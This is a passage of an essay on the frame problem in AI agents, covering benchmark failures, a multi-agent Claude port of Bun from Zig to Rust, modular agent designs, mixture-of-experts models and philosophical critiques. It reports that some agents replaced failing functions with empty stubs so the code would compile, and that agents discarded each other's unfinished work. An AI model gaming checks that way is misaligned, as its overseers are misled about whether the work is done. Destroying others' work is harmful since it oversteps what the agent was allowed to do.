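Some of this decline has causes other than a failure to find what matters. More courses can mean more exams to enter, and one mistake fails the task, so small error rates add up as they do in long plans. Claude Opus 4.5 was also limited to 200,000 tokens of context.

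But the agents also stopped looking too soon. One agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100, found no matches, and finished without checking the rest of a catalogue of more than 200. This is an example of Fodor's question of when to stop thinking, in a case where the right answer was easy to state. Other agents forgot instructions, or found the right figure and then copied it wrongly.

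These models date from late 2025, and the newest in the car-wash studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Later models may well do better.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Agents built on such models nevertheless do very large jobs. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used a then-unreleased Claude model to translate Bun, a widely used program for running software written in JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the new version passed all the existing tests after 11 days. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

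A change to one line of a program can affect any other line, so this looks like a severe case of the broad frame problem. But the agents didn't have to foresee every consequence, because two tools reported many of them. The first was the *compiler*, which turns code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. After the first draft, it listed about 16,000 errors, sorted by location, and the agents worked through them. The second was Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

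Rust's compiler also enforces limits on how code uses memory, much like those that make footprints reliable in separation logic. For instance, it normally rejects code that uses a piece of memory after giving it up. About 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer has to prevent such use instead.

Problems arose where neither tool could detect a consequence. When Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Agents sharing one copy of the code also ran commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished work. The agents still relied on Sumner to recognize that these consequences mattered. He had the reviewing agents reject workarounds that needed long justifications, banned the dangerous commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code.

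The translation from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a hidden side effect. The Zig code performed a step inside the check on that step's result, and in Zig the check always runs. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from the finished product to make it run faster, and this removed the step too. The version that programmers use for testing kept the check, so the fault appeared only in the finished product.

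Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should expect a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code to catch every mistake in a million new lines. His objection holds for behaviour that the tests don't cover, but the tests are still good evidence that the two versions behave alike where they do cover it. Ordinary use has since provided more evidence. Simon Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices. According to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed the change.

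The port shows that general models can manage many interacting effects when they get quick feedback on mistakes and can try again. A kitchen is worse in both respects, because the robot gets no list of everything it has disturbed and can't replace a broken phone with yesterday's copy.

### Modules around the model

Sumner split the job among several copies of Claude. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found that the program would release the same memory twice, although the code had compiled without errors.

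These copies were unusual modules because they shared the same weights, and therefore the same general knowledge, but each had a different task and different information. Each copy was limited in what it could read, as in Carruthers's looser sense of encapsulation. This gives an agent some of the benefits of modules without each one having to be trained separately.

Instruction files are a simpler version of the same idea. An agent may have one file about making spreadsheets and another about a company's refund rules. At the start it sees only a short description of each file, and it opens the full text when a task seems to need it. If there are 50 files of 2,000 tokens each, loading them all takes 100,000 tokens, while loading a 50-token description of each and the full text of one takes 4,500.

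Indirect evidence suggests that keeping instructions short is worthwhile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that one set of reasoning instructions produced the right answer to the car-wash question every time in a 10-line prompt, but at most 30% of the time in a 60-line prompt from a real product. The result covers only one question, and the longer prompt may have contained instructions that conflicted with the reasoning instructions.

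Loadable files also make a selector necessary again. The model has to judge from a brief description whether a file is relevant, before reading it. If the warning about spoons is in a file called "cutlery", an agent fetching a cup may never open it. A general model is a much better selector than a fixed list of keywords, but it can miss the file for the same reasons it misses the car.

Zeng and colleagues measured gains and losses from arrangements like these on tasks with 128,000 tokens of surrounding material. The most consistent gain came from letting the model write a short program that calls its tools. The program can read hundreds of records and return only the few that matter, so the rest never enter the model's input. The method raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers'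 version and to 49.3% with Anthropic's.

Using Anthropic's agent framework instead lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate to 26.7%. The framework let the model start *sub-agents*, separate copies with their own inputs, and it sometimes started many of them without the tools they needed. These returned nothing useful, so the model had to do the work itself with less room left. The difference is only five or six tasks in 75, and the framework had other features too, so this is weak evidence against sub-agents in general. The model also had to devise its own division of labour in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas Sumner spent hours preparing guides and tried his process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

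### Divisions inside the network

Some large models seem to have modules built in. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain several smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router picks two experts out of eight, each token uses only a quarter of the experts' weights, which reduces the computation needed to run a very large model.

Despite the name, an expert need not specialise in a subject such as cooking or law. The router makes a new choice for each token in each of these layers, so a single sentence about tea may pass through every expert. Training rewards the router for good predictions, and usually also for spreading the work evenly, which prevents the collapse that Mittal and colleagues observed. Neither goal requires the router to divide the work by subject, so an expert might instead handle punctuation or the beginnings of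 words. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious pattern by topic, and papers on biology and philosophy used the experts in much the same proportions.

The experts aren't encapsulated either, because attention mixes information from the rest of the input into each token before an expert receives it. A mixture of experts saves computation, but it doesn't by itself separate making tea from cleaning the cupboard.

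A network without designed modules may still learn many local rules. Millière and Buckner describe a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to represent the board, and when researchers changed its internal record of one square, its next move changed to fit. But later work suggests that it tracked the board with a large collection of separate rules instead of one consistent method. Each rule seems to have worked in some positions, and some rules conflicted with others. The collection somewhat resembles a set of approximate modules, except that nobody designed them and their boundaries are hard to find.

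Such rules can interfere with each other. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for judging whether an argument is valid, but that factual knowledge elsewhere in the network can override it when the conclusion is false. So using a single network doesn't guarantee that knowledge will affect only the judgments it should. It may also make unwanted effects harder to locate, because no designer has listed the network's parts.

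### Is formal processing bound to be brittle?

Miracchi argued in 2020 that the difficulty was deeper than any choice of architecture, because a computer responds to the formal features of its symbols, such as their shape or order, while an intelligent agent responds to what things mean. Miracchi's example is the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you bring a gift. The invitation could be spoken or written, in many different ways, and the gift could be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words might not be an invitation at all if the colleague is also a close friend, who might be asking for advice on how to invite somebody else.

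She concludes that no algorithm connecting particular inputs to particular outputs can capture the rule. A large part of following the rule is triggering the right algorithm in the right situation, and theories that treat the rule itself as a computation leave this part out. Formal systems can therefore imitate sensitivity to meaning only in restricted, carefully controlled settings, and will be brittle elsewhere.

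Language models seriously challenge this conclusion. They recognise invitations in many different wordings, even when the conversation isn't restricted to dinner parties. Miracchi may be right that no short formal rule covers all the cases, but a network with billions of weights doesn't need one. Her example of the friend is harder, because the model needs information about the friendship, which may be in neither its input nor its weights.

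The port of Bun is weaker evidence against her than it looks, because she would expect formal processing to succeed there. Formal rules largely fix the meaning of a program, and the compiler and tests controlled the setting closely. The car-wash failures fit her prediction of brittleness better, though the best models' results on Li and colleagues' pairs suggest the brittleness is shrinking.

Miracchi doesn't think machines are incapable of using relevant information, and she expects progress from studying how computation, a body and an environment work together, starting with simple robots. An agent that changes code, reads the resulting errors and tries again is a modest example of computation and environment working together, though it has no body.

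Philosophers who follow Dreyfus also emphasise the body. They think things stand out as relevant to people because people have practical skills and something at stake, not because they have stored enough facts. Transformers have weakened one part of Dreyfus's case, the regress of contexts, because each layer updates the interpretation of every word using the other words.

The claim about having something at stake is harder to test. A model that notices an obstacle and carries on regardless may seem not to care whether its plan works, but training that rewards doing what the user asks could produce the same behaviour. People with plenty at stake also forget things.

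Other critics blame the transformer itself. Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* reports on a February 2026 survey that argued that these networks lose track of important information in long tasks, and that larger models and more data alone probably wouldn't fix this. Zeng and colleagues' results support the first point. Federico Nanni, a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, went further, telling Live Science that researchers had basically found the limits of transformers. That now looks premature, since Sumner's agents translated Bun about three months later.

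Millière and Buckner reject a common inference in this debate, that a model first trained to predict words can do nothing else. They also distinguish *performance*, how well a system does on a test, from *competence*, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. A model can pass a test by exploiting a superficial pattern or fail it for reasons that have little to do with that ability.

The car-wash studies contain examples of both. On 19 of Li and colleagues' 100 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 usually made the cautious choice in both versions, so it got the version with the requirement right without responding to the requirement. Some models that failed on Wu and colleagues' traps did have the right knowledge, which they showed when asked differently. Their failures may be easier to repair, but a model that produces the relevant fact only when asked for it has not solved the broad frame problem.
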